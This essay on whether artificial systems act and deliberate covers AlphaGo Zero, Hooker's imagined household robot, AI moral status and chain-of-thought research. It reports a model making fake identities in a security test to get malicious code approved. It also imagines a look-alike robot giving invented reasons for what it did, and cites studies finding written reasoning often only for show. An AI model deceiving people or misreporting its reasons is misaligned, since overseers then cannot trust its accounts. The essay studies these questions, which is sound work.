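The maze has the same structure as the devaluation test on rats. In *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005) proposed that the brain uses both methods. They identified choice by stored values, which they call caching, with habit in the experimental sense, and the model-based method, which they call tree search because possible futures branch, with goal-directed action. Part of their evidence came from rats with brain damage. After damage to the dorsolateral striatum, a structure deep in the brain, rats kept adjusting their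 lever pressing to the food's value even after long training. Damage to parts of the prefrontal cortex made even briefly trained rats insensitive to the food's value.

Tree search makes good use of a little experience, because one new fact affects every calculation it enters, but each further step takes time and adds error. A stored value needs much more experience to become accurate, but then takes almost no computation to use. Daw and colleagues suggested that the brain follows whichever method gives the less uncertain estimate of an action's value. Their simulated rat relied on search early in training and later relied on the stored value of pressing the lever. When it had two responses that earned different foods, it kept using search, as real rats seem to do.

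The theory also gives a new explanation of why Balleine's rats had to taste the sugar again before they made the first of their two responses less often. On this account, tasting it makes the search less uncertain, so the search takes over from the stored value. Daw and colleagues predict that rats with a disabled caching system would not need to taste the sugar again.

They reject the idea that habit is an irrational interference with reason. In their model both methods serve the same ends, and the stored value is sometimes the better guide. This fits the case of the woman who drives home past the church, since on most evenings her usual left turn takes her where a fresh calculation would.

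### AlphaGo Zero with and without search

AlphaGo Zero is built around a neural network, a very large formula whose numerical settings change during training. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes a network that takes the position and its recent history as input and gives a probability for each possible move and an estimate of how likely the current player is to win.

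The search uses this network many times. Each simulation follows a line of promising moves until it reaches a position the program has not yet examined. The network evaluates that position, and the program updates the average value of every move that led to it. In the first training run, the program ran 1,600 simulations for each move, which took about 0.4 seconds. It then favoured the moves it had explored most.

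AlphaGo Zero started from random play and played only against itself. After each round of games, it adjusted the network to bring the move probabilities closer to the search results and the predictions closer to who had won. The improved network then made the next searches better. The program's stored responses are therefore largely condensed searches, rather like the gear changes that a learner driver first has to work out and later just makes.

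In the final tournament, AlphaGo Zero had an Elo rating of 5,185 with search, while its network alone had 3,055. A lead of 200 Elo points means winning about three games in four. Taken at face value, a gap of 2,130 points would give the network alone fewer than one win in 100,000 games against the full program. Even so, the network's rating was only slightly below the 3,144 of the earlier AlphaGo version that had used search to defeat the European champion in 2015.

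Later work on chess found smaller gaps. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) reports a tournament that included AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo Zero, and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on the same principles. The table gives the results beside the Go ratings, which are on a different scale.

| Program | Network's preferred move | Network's evaluation of positions | With search |
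|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero (Go) | 3,055 | not reported | 5,185 |
| AlphaZero (chess) | 1,777 | 1,992 | 2,470 |
| Leela Chess Zero (chess) | 2,292 | 2,418 | 2,858 |

The middle column involves more lookahead than it seems to. A program that chooses moves by evaluating positions has to compute the position each legal move would produce, which amounts to looking one move ahead.

Ruoss and colleagues also trained their own chess network. They used the engine Stockfish, which does search, to estimate the value of about 15 billion moves from 10 million human games, and trained the network to predict these values. When it plays, the network only estimates the value of each legal move and picks the move with the highest value. It reached a rating of 2,895 in fast games against people on the website Lichess, which is grandmaster level, though only 2,299 against other programs. It solved 95.4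 per cent of 10,000 chess puzzles, and it cannot have memorised most of them, because its training data contained only 1.33 per cent of the puzzles' starting positions.

The strongest chess engines still search. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives ratings of 3,652 for Stockfish and 3,444 for Leela in April 2026. These ratings come from a list for computers, so we cannot compare them directly with Lichess ratings.

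A network that plays without search may still do something like looking ahead internally. In 2024 Erik Jenner and colleagues found that they could often read the best move two turns later from the internal states of a Leela chess network. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, altered a newer network's internal features one at a time and measured how the probability of each move changed. The network processed several candidate moves largely in parallel. For one move, they identified features that carried information about the support of White's bishop and the defence provided by Black's rook.

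That move was checkmate, but the network gave it a probability of only 28.8 per cent. It gave 35.8 per cent to a pawn capture, apparently because it put too much weight on defensive considerations involving another pawn. A beginner who tried the queen move on a spare board would see that the game was over. So even if the network looks ahead in some way, it does not reliably check what a move leads to, whereas a search does.

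### Learning and minimal agency

Butlin thinks that systems trained by reinforcement learning are agents in a minimal sense. He starts from the philosopher Fred Dretske's theory that behaviour is action if the system has learned to produce it in response to an internal state, partly because that state indicates something about the environment. On this theory, a bird that learns to eat red pellets is acting, and so is a program that learns to label pictures of pandas. But Butlin finds it implausible that such a program pursues any goal.

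Butlin therefore adds that the learning must be sensitive to *instrumental value*. The system has to learn to produce an output because of what that output makes possible later. AlphaGo Zero seems to qualify, since it learned to make moves that pay off only much later in the game. Butlin's view does not require search, so the network alone would also be an agent. It would remain one after training stopped, because its moves would still result from the right kind of learning.

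On this view, surprisingly, two chess networks can play about equally well but differ in whether they are agents. Leela's network, choosing its preferred move, and the network that Ruoss and colleagues trained on Stockfish's evaluations had tournament ratings of 2,292 and 2,299. Leela learned by playing, while the other network learned, under supervision, to reproduce another program's evaluations, and Butlin denies that mimicking an agent in this way makes a system an agent. He also denies that planning is enough. A program that only searches, using a model its programmers supplied, has learned nothing, and he thinks it has little autonomy.

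Butlin defends this reliance on history by comparing goals with biological functions. A heart has the function of pumping blood because earlier hearts survived by pumping it, and he argues that a history of learning can similarly give a whole system a goal. This answers the complaint that winning is only the engineers' goal. The engineers chose the reward, but natural selection shaped what rats like to eat, and we still say the rat itself wants the pellet. The answer is less convincing for the two chess networks, because if someone found a network without knowing how it had learned, no test of its play would show whether it was an agent.

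In "Reinforcement Learning and Artificial Agency" (2023), Butlin goes further and argues that systems which use a model to search ahead can do something we may reasonably call acting for reasons. This is plausible, at least on Davidson's account. When AlphaGo Zero searches, it represents what a move would lead to and how good that would be, and it makes the move because of both. These states play part of the role of a belief and a desire, as similar states do in the rat that stops pressing a lever for food it has come to dislike.

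### Whether searching is deliberating

A search comes close to meeting the definition of deliberation that Adlam, McQueen and Waegell (2025) give in *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon*. They mainly argue that a system governed only by quantum mechanics could not be an agent, because deliberating requires copying information that such a system cannot copy. An agent, in their sense, builds a model of the world, uses copies of it to work out where each possible action would lead, and can reliably perform the best one.

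Their example is someone deciding whether to walk to campus or take the bus when there is a 0.8 chance of rain. She values exercise at +5 and getting wet at −10, so walking is worth −5 if it rains and +5 if it stays dry. The expected value of walking is (0.8 × −5) + (0.2 × 5) = −3, so she should take the bus if its expected value is higher. AlphaGo Zero goes through similar steps when it searches, though its programmers gave it the rules of Go instead of having it discover them. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) likewise makes modelling the outcomes of one's possible actions the essential property of an agent, and it includes artificial agents.

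Bergstra (2012), in *Decision Taking versus Action Determination*, seems to disagree, since one of his headings is "Software agents choose without deciding", but he uses "decision" in a special sense. Someone who takes a decision acts in a particular role, with explicit intentions and expectations, and produces a piece of information for others to act on, such as a signed contract. He calls working out what to do next *action determination*. A driver who brakes at a red light only determines an action, and in Bergstra's view people take decisions much less often than we suppose. He admits that his definition is "exotic". He also allows that action determination may involve explicit reasoning, so a program could deliberate, in the sense used here, without taking a decision in his sense.

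A more common objection is that AlphaGo Zero cannot ask whether winning is worthwhile. But Aristotle's doctor does not ask whether healing is worthwhile either, and if deliberation required questioning one's ends, much of what doctors and generals do would not be deliberation. Adlam and colleagues also assume that an agent's values are fixed. Aristotle adds that when there are several ways to reach an end, people consider which is easiest and best, and this is close to comparing moves. The doctor works backwards from health while the program works forwards from the moves, but both connect an end with a step they can take now.

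The objection does point to a real difference, however. The doctor has other ends besides healing, and may give up a treatment that would ruin the patient's family. AlphaGo Zero has nothing to set against winning. (It resigns hopeless games, but only when its estimate falls below a threshold.)

The doctor also knows what his end is. If the rules of Go changed so that the player with less territory won, a human player could start playing for the new goal on her first move, but AlphaGo Zero's network would still favor moves that used to win. Its search would not help much in the opening, because it stops long before the end of the game and relies on the network's old estimates from there. Daw and colleagues mention this mixture of partial search and stored values as common practice in reinforcement learning. AlphaGo Zero's search is therefore less like the second program in the maze than it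 first appears. The goal of winning has shaped all its evaluations, but the program cannot revise them just because the goal has changed. It lacks roughly what Aquinas thought animals lacked when he said that they do not know the end *as* an end.

### Weighing and being moved

A critic may also say that the program doesn't weigh reasons. A human player might think that a move secures the corner but leaves a group of stones weak, and decide that the corner matters more. AlphaGo Zero's search compares moves by a single number, an estimate of the chance of winning, adjusted to favor moves it has tried less. On the critic's view, the search compares totals without weighing the considerations that make them up.

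Some of the weighing may take place inside the network. When Leela's network played without search, the bishop's support and the rook's defence both affected the probability it gave the checkmating move, much as considerations for and against the move would. If AlphaGo Zero's network is similar, the part of the program that most resembles weighing considerations is the part that Daw and colleagues would class with habit, while the part that looks ahead mainly adds up results.

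Still, a consideration can influence a choice without the chooser taking it to favour anything. One sign that someone treats a fact as a reason is that she can reconsider how much it matters. A chess player who hears that she is worrying too much about a pawn can see the point and look at the position again. Search can correct a program's initial estimate of a move, since trying the queen move would reveal the checkmate, and training would then move the network towards the better answer. But this corrects only the estimate. The program has no view about whether the pawn was a good reason for caution, and Lin and colleagues, not the program, diagnosed the mistake.

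Searching is probably a simple kind of deliberation by Aristotle's undemanding standard. It does not meet the stricter standard, because the program does not treat anything *as* counting for or against a move.

### Turning the search off

If we accept the undemanding standard, the capacity condition has an odd result. Two computers could run the same AlphaGo Zero network without search, one with the search software installed but turned off and the other with it deleted. In any position, both would make the same calculation and play the same move. Yet only the first can deliberate, so under the condition only the first can count as acting.

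The man and the dog that lunge for the meat raised a similar problem. In that case, a defender could follow Boyle and say that reason had transformed the man's desire, so the two lunges only looked alike. The defender cannot say this about the computers, because the same searches trained both networks.

He can appeal to the connection condition instead. Search software that only an engineer can turn on is no more connected with the first computer's move than Parks's ability to deliberate was with his drive. On this view neither computer acts. It would be different if the program itself started a search whenever the network's probabilities were spread evenly over several moves, as they were in the position with the missed checkmate. A rule like the one Daw and colleagues propose for the brain would do this. The program would then make routine moves from its network and search in uncertain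 positions, and even its routine moves would be connected with its ability to search.

Such a program would be more like the woman on her usual road, but its only goal would be winning, so it would have no other goal that could interrupt its play. When her passenger says "Chemist!", she pulls over because she remembers something else she meant to do, not because she was unsure of the way.

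## The household robot that gives reasons: proposed tests for artificial agents

In *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical*, Hooker (2018) imagines a household robot that can explain what it does, unlike AlphaGo Zero, which cannot explain why it prefers one move to another. When its owner asks why the dishes are unwashed, the robot replies that its joints are starting to rust and that it believes washing dishes would make them worse. She asks how it knows, and it replies that the mechanic found the rust at a regular check-up and advised it to avoid water until he could apply a rustproof coating. Hooker thinks that if the owner can routinely talk to the robot like this, she can rationally regard it as an agent.

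### Causes and reasons

Hooker defines an action as behaviour that we can explain by its causes, such as the activity of nerves or circuits, and can also reasonably explain as the outcome of deliberation in which the agent gave reasons for it. An agent is a being capable of action.

A mosquito's bite has only a causal explanation, because it is unreasonable to suppose that the mosquito considered its hunger and decided to bite. Hooker concludes that a mosquito is not an agent. A man's hiccup also has only a causal explanation, but the man is an agent because he can do other things for reasons. If he holds his breath because he has often heard that this stops hiccups and thinks it worth a try, he is acting. His reasons can be poor, as long as they are coherent enough to explain what he did.

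The mosquito fails something like the capacity condition, and the hiccup fails something like the connection condition. Hooker uses explanation by reasons to cover both cases. A creature is an agent if some of its behaviour can be explained by reasons, and a particular movement is an action if it can be explained that way.

Hooker doesn't think it matters if the owner knows the robot's program so well that, with enough time, she could work out everything it will do. He contrasts his view with one he attributes to Dennett, that a machine becomes a candidate for free agency only when its behaviour is too complex to explain mechanically.

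It is less clear whether Hooker requires the robot to deliberate. He mentions deliberation in his definition, but he asks only that it be *reasonable* to explain the behaviour that way. If the explanation must also be true, the robot must have deliberated in some form about the dishes. Otherwise, it need not have deliberated at all. The man who smashed the plate would probably fail on either reading, since he could name nothing he thought favoured smashing it.

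Hooker also concludes that all actions are ethical, which is very hard to accept. Someone who lies because it is convenient has to accept convenience as a reason for everyone to lie. But if everyone lied whenever it was convenient, nobody would believe the lies, and lying would no longer work. Hooker infers that the liar's reasons are incoherent and cannot explain what he did, so his lying is mere behaviour, not action. Yet a swindler plans his lies, adjusts them to his listener and could tell an accomplice exactly why he told each one. His reasons explain his conduct even if he could not want everyone to act on them. We can reject Hooker's conclusion and still use the rest of his criterion.

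### Brushing one's teeth

The robot doesn't need a reason for every movement of its arms. Hooker says it can start a preprogrammed sequence of movements, just as people rely on habit when they drive or brush their teeth. In his view, people still exercise agency during these routines as long as they choose when to start them.

A robot's built-in routine is only partly like a person's habit of brushing their teeth. People acquire that habit by brushing, whereas a sequence installed at the factory is closer to a wasp's instinct. The routine's origin may not matter much if the robot can change it. Suppose the owner tells the robot that its scrubbing scratches her pans. If it then scrubs more gently, or skips the good pans, its routine has the main features of a habit in the strict sense. If only the mechanic can alter the sequence, the routine is more like a thermostat's heating schedule.

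Hooker also puts too much weight on the choice to begin. The woman on her usual road could still brake for the child mid-routine. A robot that chose to start washing up but could not stop when a toddler put a hand in the sink would have much less control than she has. A man on a playground slide also chooses when to start, but he has little control over most of what follows.

### Reasons invented afterwards

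Suppose another firm sells a robot that looks like Hooker's and gives the same answers. It skips the washing-up whenever its battery falls below 30 per cent, and a separate program produces its explanations. When the owner asks about the dishes, that program searches the maintenance log for anything that would justify leaving them, finds the mechanic's note about rust and composes an answer from it. We can suppose that Hooker's robot, by contrast, left the dishes because of the mechanic's advice.

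An owner who only talks to the robots cannot tell them apart, so citing the rust is an equally reasonable way for her to explain what either one did. If a reasonable explanation is enough, both robots left the dishes because of the rust. That is false of the look-alike. As Davidson argued with his example of the man who visits his aunt, an agent can have a good reason for doing something without doing it for that reason. Hooker could reply that the explanation stops being reasonable once the owner learns how the look-alike works. But then facts about causes could defeat an explanation by reasons, and the two kinds of explanation would be less independent than he suggests.

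The owner could tell the two robots apart without opening either one. Once the mechanic has applied the coating, Hooker's robot goes back to washing up, but the look-alike still leaves the dishes when its battery is low and now gives a worn seal in its wrist as the reason.

Hooker suggests in passing that engineers might teach a robot's network to "concoct reasons" for what it does, and then put the reasons through ethical tests. This would help if the network produced the reasons before the robot moved, and the robot stayed still when they failed the tests. The reasons would then help to control what the robot does, even though they did not prompt it. Reasons produced only afterwards would be no better than the look-alike's excuses.

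People invent reasons too. In a well-known 1977 paper, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported that shoppers explained their choice among identical pairs of stockings by the quality of the pair they had picked. But the shoppers did choose a pair, and were wrong only about why they preferred it. Similarly, the look-alike's false explanation shows that it did not leave the dishes because of the rust, but it may have left them for another reason. (The same doubt arises about the reasoning that language models write out, and researchers have tested whether it really produces their answers.)

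### What best explains the robot

In *Can AI systems have free will?*, List (2025) offers a test that relies less on what a machine says about itself. He thinks a system has free will if it is an intentional agent, has alternative possibilities to choose from, and has causal control over what it does. An intentional agent pursues goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires. We test whether a system meets these conditions by asking whether we have good explanatory reasons to think it does.

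In List's example of causal control, his intention to vote "yes" controls the raising of his arm if he would not have raised it without that intention and would still have raised it with that intention in similar circumstances. The rustproof coating tests for the same kind of dependence in the robots. Hooker's robot passes, because it washes the dishes once it no longer believes that water will harm it. The look-alike's remarks about rust don't control whether it washes the dishes, but its record of its battery level does. If we also have good grounds for saying that it aims not to run down halfway through a job, List could treat it as an agent that leaves the dishes to avoid running down and misreports its reason.

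Alternative possibilities are harder to find in a machine whose program fixes what it does next. List answers that what is possible depends on the level at which we describe the system. The robot can only leave the dishes if we specify the exact state of every circuit, but it could wash them or leave them if we specify only that it is standing at the sink, believes it is rusting and wants a clean kitchen. List thinks the coarser description is the relevant one, because when we explain why an agent did one thing, we assume it could have done another.

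Steward would not accept this, since she requires that the cow could have moved differently even if *everything* beforehand had been the same. List must also rely on the claim that we explain the robot best by describing it as choosing. A coarse description that leaves several outcomes open is not enough, because a rough description of the clouds leaves open whether it will rain tomorrow, and clouds do not make choices.

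List's test for free will does not require deliberation. An agent has to evaluate its options, but it can do so quickly and instinctively, and List finds it plausible that great apes have free will. Free will in his sense is also narrower than action. He denies that people who act from compulsion have it, but the neighbour who compulsively keeps driving back to check the road is still pursuing a goal and acts each time. Of List's conditions, intentional agency is the closest to the ability to act.

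Whether Hooker's robot passes List's test depends on how it works. List denies free will to a thermostat and to a simple chess computer because we can explain them equally well without mentioning choice. The chess computer just follows a rule that leads from each position to the next. If the household robot has an instruction to skip wet jobs whenever a rust warning is on, and a few stock sentences about rust, List should deny it free will too, even though its owner could have Hooker's conversation with it. List would be more willing to grant free will to a robot that weighed the risk of rust against the guests due at seven, in ways that nobody could practically trace through its program. AlphaGo Zero might also pass, since saying that it is trying to win explains far more than following the calculations in its network could.

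List argues that the need to explain a system as an agent is only *evidence* that it is one, much as a driving licence is evidence that someone can drive. So, on his view, a robot would not lose its free will just because engineers became better at tracing programs. But the evidence can mislead, because every engineer might also fail to trace a badly written tangle of rules.

### Acting in the light of the rust

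The robot might act for a reason whether or not it has free will. Sandis (2021), in *Do Robots Act for Reasons?*, separates two uses of the word "reason". If he misses a lecture because he overslept, his oversleeping is a reason *why* he missed it, but not a reason *for which* he missed it. It could be a reason for which he goes to see his doctor. There are always reasons why a robot behaves as it does, some in its programming and some in its surroundings. Sandis asks whether a robot can also act on considerations that it takes to favour what it does. He thinks this matters because machines that make important decisions for us ought to make them for reasons.

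If rust had jammed the robot's elbow, it would explain why the dishes were dirty, but it would not be the robot's reason for leaving them. In the look-alike, the rust neither explains the dirty dishes nor is the robot's reason for leaving them. In Hooker's robot, the rust is a much better candidate for the robot's reason, but we still need to know whether the robot *takes* the rust to count against washing up.

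The owner can test this by arguing with the robot. She tells it that the mechanic was worried about soaking, and that rinsing a few glasses in rubber gloves would do no harm. If the robot checks this against the advice, accepts the point and rinses the glasses, it is treating the rust as something that matters to some extent and in some circumstances. If it repeats its sentence about rust, or agrees with her and does nothing, there is little reason to think it treats the rust as a reason for anything.

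A person can act for a reason in this sense without deliberating, as the woman does when she takes her umbrella because it is raining. But a robot that can reconsider how much the rust matters can weigh considerations for and against washing up, so a robot that passes the owner's test probably satisfies the capacity condition too.

A stricter critic may object that the robot did not choose its goals. Spiegel (2024), in *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence*, reports that philosophers expect an agent to have deliberated about its intentions at some point, and so deny agency to artificial systems that cannot deliberate about and evaluate goals of their own. This requirement is stronger than the capacity condition, and Spiegel doubts that the boundary is absolute. Hooker sees no problem with goals that engineers have fixed in advance, because nature and society do much the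 same to people. Striano, in *Can artificial agents act?*, argues that purposeful behaviour is enough for agency. He wants to extend agency to every artificial entity, so on his view both robots act, whether or not either can deliberate.

Fourie (2026), in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, asks instead what *type* of agent an AI system might be. Agency can be moral or legal, individual or collective, and human or non-human, which gives eight combinations. Fourie calls three of them conventional, including the legal agency of an adult or a corporation that signs a contract. Another three are contested, such as that of a nation that bears moral responsibility. The remaining two, legal and moral agency in an individual non-human, are controversial, and the household robot would belong with these.

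Fourie's typology classifies kinds of agency and includes no test of deliberation for the robot to pass or fail. Fourie defines legal agency as a legal person's ability to change rights and duties through its actions, intentional or not. Lawyers have traditionally denied legal agency to animals partly because animals cannot deliberate, but Fourie notes that the formal concept of legal personhood does not exclude them. A legislature could therefore make the robot a legal agent without finding out whether it weighs reasons. Moral agency requires much more, and Fourie doubts that any AI system has it.

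### Whether the owner may throw the robot away

Hooker thinks that if the robot is an agent, its owner may not throw it away because she wants a newer model. She also may not lock it in a closet against its will while she is on holiday, as long as it is behaving properly. If she thwarts its plans for some reason, she has to accept that the same reason could justify someone in thwarting hers. Hooker doubts that machines have any welfare to protect, so he bases this duty on their agency alone. He admits that the duty could leave people with a growing population of obsolete machines that they may not discard.

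Wilcox (2020), in *Animals and the Agency Account of Moral Status*, also bases moral status on agency, which he defines as the capacity for intentional action. He argues that all agents have moral status and that nothing else does. On his account, an agent has an interest in going on living and in making its own choices, so it can be wrong to interfere with an animal even for its own good.

Wilcox doesn't think agents need to deliberate. A professional tennis player has no time to deliberate during a match, and may not be able to reconstruct her reasons afterwards, but we still call her shots sensible or foolish. Animals might respond to reasons in the same way. A critic could say that real agents can also step back from their reasons and endorse or reject them. Wilcox borrows the philosopher Mark Rowlands's reply that if following one's strongest reason isn't enough for control, neither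 is endorsing that reason because of a stronger, higher-level one. On this view, adding a further level only postpones the problem.

This is a serious objection to the view that deliberation gives people a special kind of control. A defender of the capacity condition could concede the point and say instead that deliberation matters because it lets people take account of things they would otherwise have overlooked, so when they overlook something, we can fairly ask them why.

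Wilcox also argues that agents and sentient beings are the same beings. He favours theories on which pleasure comes from satisfying a desire for something for its own sake, so any being that can feel pleasure has desires. Combined with beliefs, or with something simpler such as a rat's mental map, these desires give it reasons to act. Conversely, an agent must want something for its own sake, or it would have no motive to pursue the means to anything. Since satisfying such a desire brings pleasure, Wilcox concludes that every agent is sentient.

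If this is right, Hooker's robot either wants something for its own sake and can feel pleasure, or is no more an agent than "a lily growing towards the light". But the step from desire to pleasure is doubtful. A woman may want her estranged brother to be happy, for his own sake, and he may become happy without her ever hearing about it. Her desire is then satisfied, but she feels no pleasure. Even if all pleasure depends on desire, it doesn't follow that everything with a desire can feel pleasure.

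*Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024) treats consciousness and agency as separate properties. It argues that there is a realistic possibility that some AI systems will be conscious, "robustly agentic" or both in the near future, and that either property might give them moral status. It distinguishes three levels of agency. An intentional agent pursues goals through beliefs, desires and intentions. A reflective agent can also endorse or reject these attitudes, and a rational agent can assess whether they are justified. Hooker's robot may be an intentional agent, but it would be a rational one only if it could assess whether its concern about rust was excessive.

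*Response to Taking AI Welfare Seriously*, a post on the forum LessWrong, finds agency unconvincing as a separate route to moral status. Welfare typically presupposes that things can go better or worse *for* the entity, and the post questions how that is possible if the entity experiences nothing when its goals fail.

Other writers think that an AI system could have moral status without being conscious. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) takes seriously the possibility that an imagined AI system called Antony would have moral status because of his desires or his agency, even if he could not be conscious. *Artificial Persons* (2026) describes further arguments for this view. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that leading theories of well-being and of mental states together imply that certain AI systems may have well-being without consciousness. Ladak concludes that sufficiently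 complex preferences and goals may be enough for moral standing.

These writers disagree mainly about whether frustrating a goal can harm something that feels nothing, a question that has little to do with deliberation. A dog cannot deliberate, but kicking it for fun clearly wrongs it. If agency grounds moral status, the lesser kind that dogs have is probably enough. The strict sense of "action" seems more relevant to what we can blame an agent for.

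### Who pays for a chatbot's mistake

Courts and legislatures have already had to decide who is liable when an artificial system causes harm. After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It told him that he could buy a ticket and claim the reduction within 90 days. The airline's actual policy, given on another page of the website, did not allow claims after travel, and Air Canada refused to refund the difference. Moffatt took the dispute to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, where Christopher Rivers ruled for him in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* in February 2024.

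The airline argued that it was not liable for information given by its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers took this to suggest that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, a suggestion he called remarkable. He held that the chatbot was part of the website and that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. He awarded Moffatt about 650 Canadian dollars in damages.

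Rivers did not have to decide whether the chatbot had acted. He said it made no difference whether the information came from an ordinary web page or a chatbot. The airline would probably also have been liable if a human clerk had given the same advice, because employers generally have to answer for mistakes that employees make at work. Its liability for the chatbot's mistake therefore cannot show whether the chatbot is more like a clerk, who acts, or a web page, which doesn't.

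California has legislated against a similar excuse. Under AB 316, in force since January 2026, people who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot defend themselves by saying that it caused the harm autonomously. An injured person still has to prove the rest of the case, and the defendant can still dispute what caused the harm or whether anyone could have foreseen it. The law leaves open whether AI systems act autonomously. People can be liable for something they did not do themselves, as dog owners in California are when their dogs bite someone.

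The court that tried Kenneth Parks was deciding whether to punish him, so it had to ask whether he had acted. Rivers had to decide whether the airline or the passenger should bear a loss, not whether to punish the chatbot.

Hooker thinks we should stop asking whether the machine or its designer is "responsible", since all behaviour has causes, and instead look for rules that encourage good results. His model is American product liability, which can make manufacturers pay for defects even if they were careful. Striano objects that holding the makers of a trained system responsible for everything it later does would be like holding his parents or teachers responsible for what he is writing. This is a reason not to blame the makers for everything, but it doesn't show that they should never have to pay, since insurers often pay for damage they did nothing to cause.

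Fourie is more worried about conduct that nobody can trace to a particular human decision. In one of his examples, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Anthropic's model Mythos 5 created fake identities during a security test and tried to persuade a software maintainer to approve malicious code. Fourie suggests considering legal agency for sufficiently capable systems, while still holding the people who build and use them responsible. He admits it would then be hard to work out what duties such a system could bear and how anyone could hold it to account.

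Even this would not settle whether the system acts. *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* (2026) points out that corporations, trusts and states have legal agency without being conscious, because it serves purposes such as organising liability. A legislature could give the household robot the same status and require its owner to insure it. If the robot left the tap running and flooded a neighbour's ceiling, the neighbour could then sue it, and could sue the look-alike on the same terms.

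## The language-model agent: whether its written reasoning is deliberation

Hooker's robot is imaginary, but programs that carry out tasks and produce written reasons for their actions are already in use. Most of them rely on a *language model*, a neural network trained on a very large amount of text to predict what comes next. Given some text, the network assigns a probability to each *token* (a word or part of a word) that might follow. A procedure then picks one token, usually at random in proportion to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again.

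A *language-model agent* can also do things. It consists of a language model and a *harness*, ordinary computer code wrapped around the model (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026, *Agentic Large Language Models*). Suppose a traveller's conference in Lisbon has moved by a day, and she asks an agent to sort out her hotel. The harness sends the model her message and a list of tools, such as ones for looking up and cancelling bookings. The model writes a request to look up the booking. The harness carries out the request and adds the result to the text, and the model writes its next request. This repeats until the model writes a closing message to the traveller.

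Many models also write a *chain of thought*, which is text that works through a problem before the answer or the next step. The chain stays in the text that the network reads, so it can affect every token that follows. But the network also reads the traveller's message and the hotel's answer, and these may determine what it does regardless of what the chain contains.

Ordinary descriptions of these systems can prejudge whether they are agents. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* that the verb "says" in "ChatGPT says that Paris is the capital of France" casts the program as a speaker. Similarly, calling an output a "choice" doesn't show that anything chose it.

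### Three ways to cancel a booking

The hotel will move the traveller's booking for €40 or cancel it for free. If the agent cancels, it can book a cheaper hotel that is a longer walk from the conference.

In the first version of the story, the agent writes no reasoning and cancels at once. In the second, it writes that the fee is high and the walk is only ten minutes longer, concludes that cancelling is better, and cancels. If the fee had been €5, it would have moved the booking. In the third, it writes the same words, but something had settled the outcome before it wrote any of them, and it would have cancelled whatever the fee.

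Only the second agent is a candidate for deliberation, because only its written comparison of the options helps determine what it does. The third agent's chain is like the excuses of the look-alike robot, which blamed rust when its battery was low. The first agent may compare the options somewhere inside its network, as the chess network without search seemed to, but it writes no comparison.

The first cancellation might still satisfy both the capacity and connection conditions if the agent would have stopped to weigh the options had the hotel charged €300 to cancel. The agent would then be like a Go program that searches only when it is unsure of a move.

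The traveller cannot distinguish the second version from the third by reading the chain of thought. To tell them apart, researchers have to alter it or look inside the network.

### Cutting and altering the reasoning

If a model's written reasoning helps determine its choice, changing the reasoning should sometimes change the choice. Tamera Lanham and colleagues tested this in 2023 by cutting the reasoning short or inserting mistakes, then making the model answer. The answers changed often on some tasks and hardly ever on others. In 2025 Zidi Xiong and colleagues inserted altered steps into the reasoning of newer models trained to reason at length, and found that the models followed some steps and ignored others.

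Where the experimenter cuts the reasoning matters. *Why2Speak* (2026) studied models that can either act or abstain, using *probes*, simple classifiers for predicting the choice from the activity inside the network. It applied them a quarter, half and three-quarters of the way through the reasoning, and again at its end, and found that the decision formed late. A cut at the halfway point therefore came before the model had typically settled on a choice, so it could still decide differently. We would expect this in the second version of the cancellation, where the first half of the chain might mention the fee and the walk without yet comparing them.

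The difficulty of the task probably matters too. In *Reasoning Theater* (2026), Siddharth Boppana and colleagues compared what probes could detect with what a reader could gather from the chain. On easy factual questions, the probes often found the answer long before a reader could, and much of the later reasoning was therefore for show. On hard science questions, the answer was more likely to form during the reasoning. An agent may therefore need its chain to add up three fares and two fees, even if it doesn't need one to answer a simple request.

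### Reading the choice before the reasoning begins

The most direct evidence for the third version comes from *Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave two small open-weight models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, requests from two datasets, When2Call and BFCL, to which the model could respond by either calling a tool or not. They trained probes to predict the model's choice from its internal state just before it wrote the first token of its reasoning.

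They measured how often a probe gave a higher score to a case in which the model went on to call a tool than to one in which it did not. Guessing would do this 50 per cent of the time. The best probes did it over 90 per cent of the time for both models on both sets of requests, and over 95 per cent in three of the four combinations. The early prediction also agreed more than 80 per cent of the time with one made at the end of the reasoning.

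But we can often predict a decision before anyone makes it. A woman may know what her husband will order before he opens the menu, and he may still read it and choose. The state of the network before the reasoning reflects the request and the available tools, which may be enough to predict where sensible reasoning would lead. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) gives this reply some support. It also describes a probe that works before the model writes anything, but this probe predicts whether the task *needs* a tool. The researchers use the prediction to write a short opening sentence for the model, which steers it towards a better choice. The model would not need this help if it always acted on the information in its own network, so information about the right choice can be present before the model is committed to making it.

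Esakkiraja and colleagues therefore changed the network's state. They subtracted its average state before "no tool" responses from its average state before tool calls to get a direction associated with calling a tool. They then shifted the state along this direction or against it. The table shows how often the strongest shift reversed what the model did, with 100 test cases for each figure.

| Model and requests | Written reasoning | Tool calls prevented | Tool calls induced |
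|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | on | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | off | 18% | 29% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | on | 26% | 53% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | off | 20% | 27% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | on | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | on | 58% | 79% |

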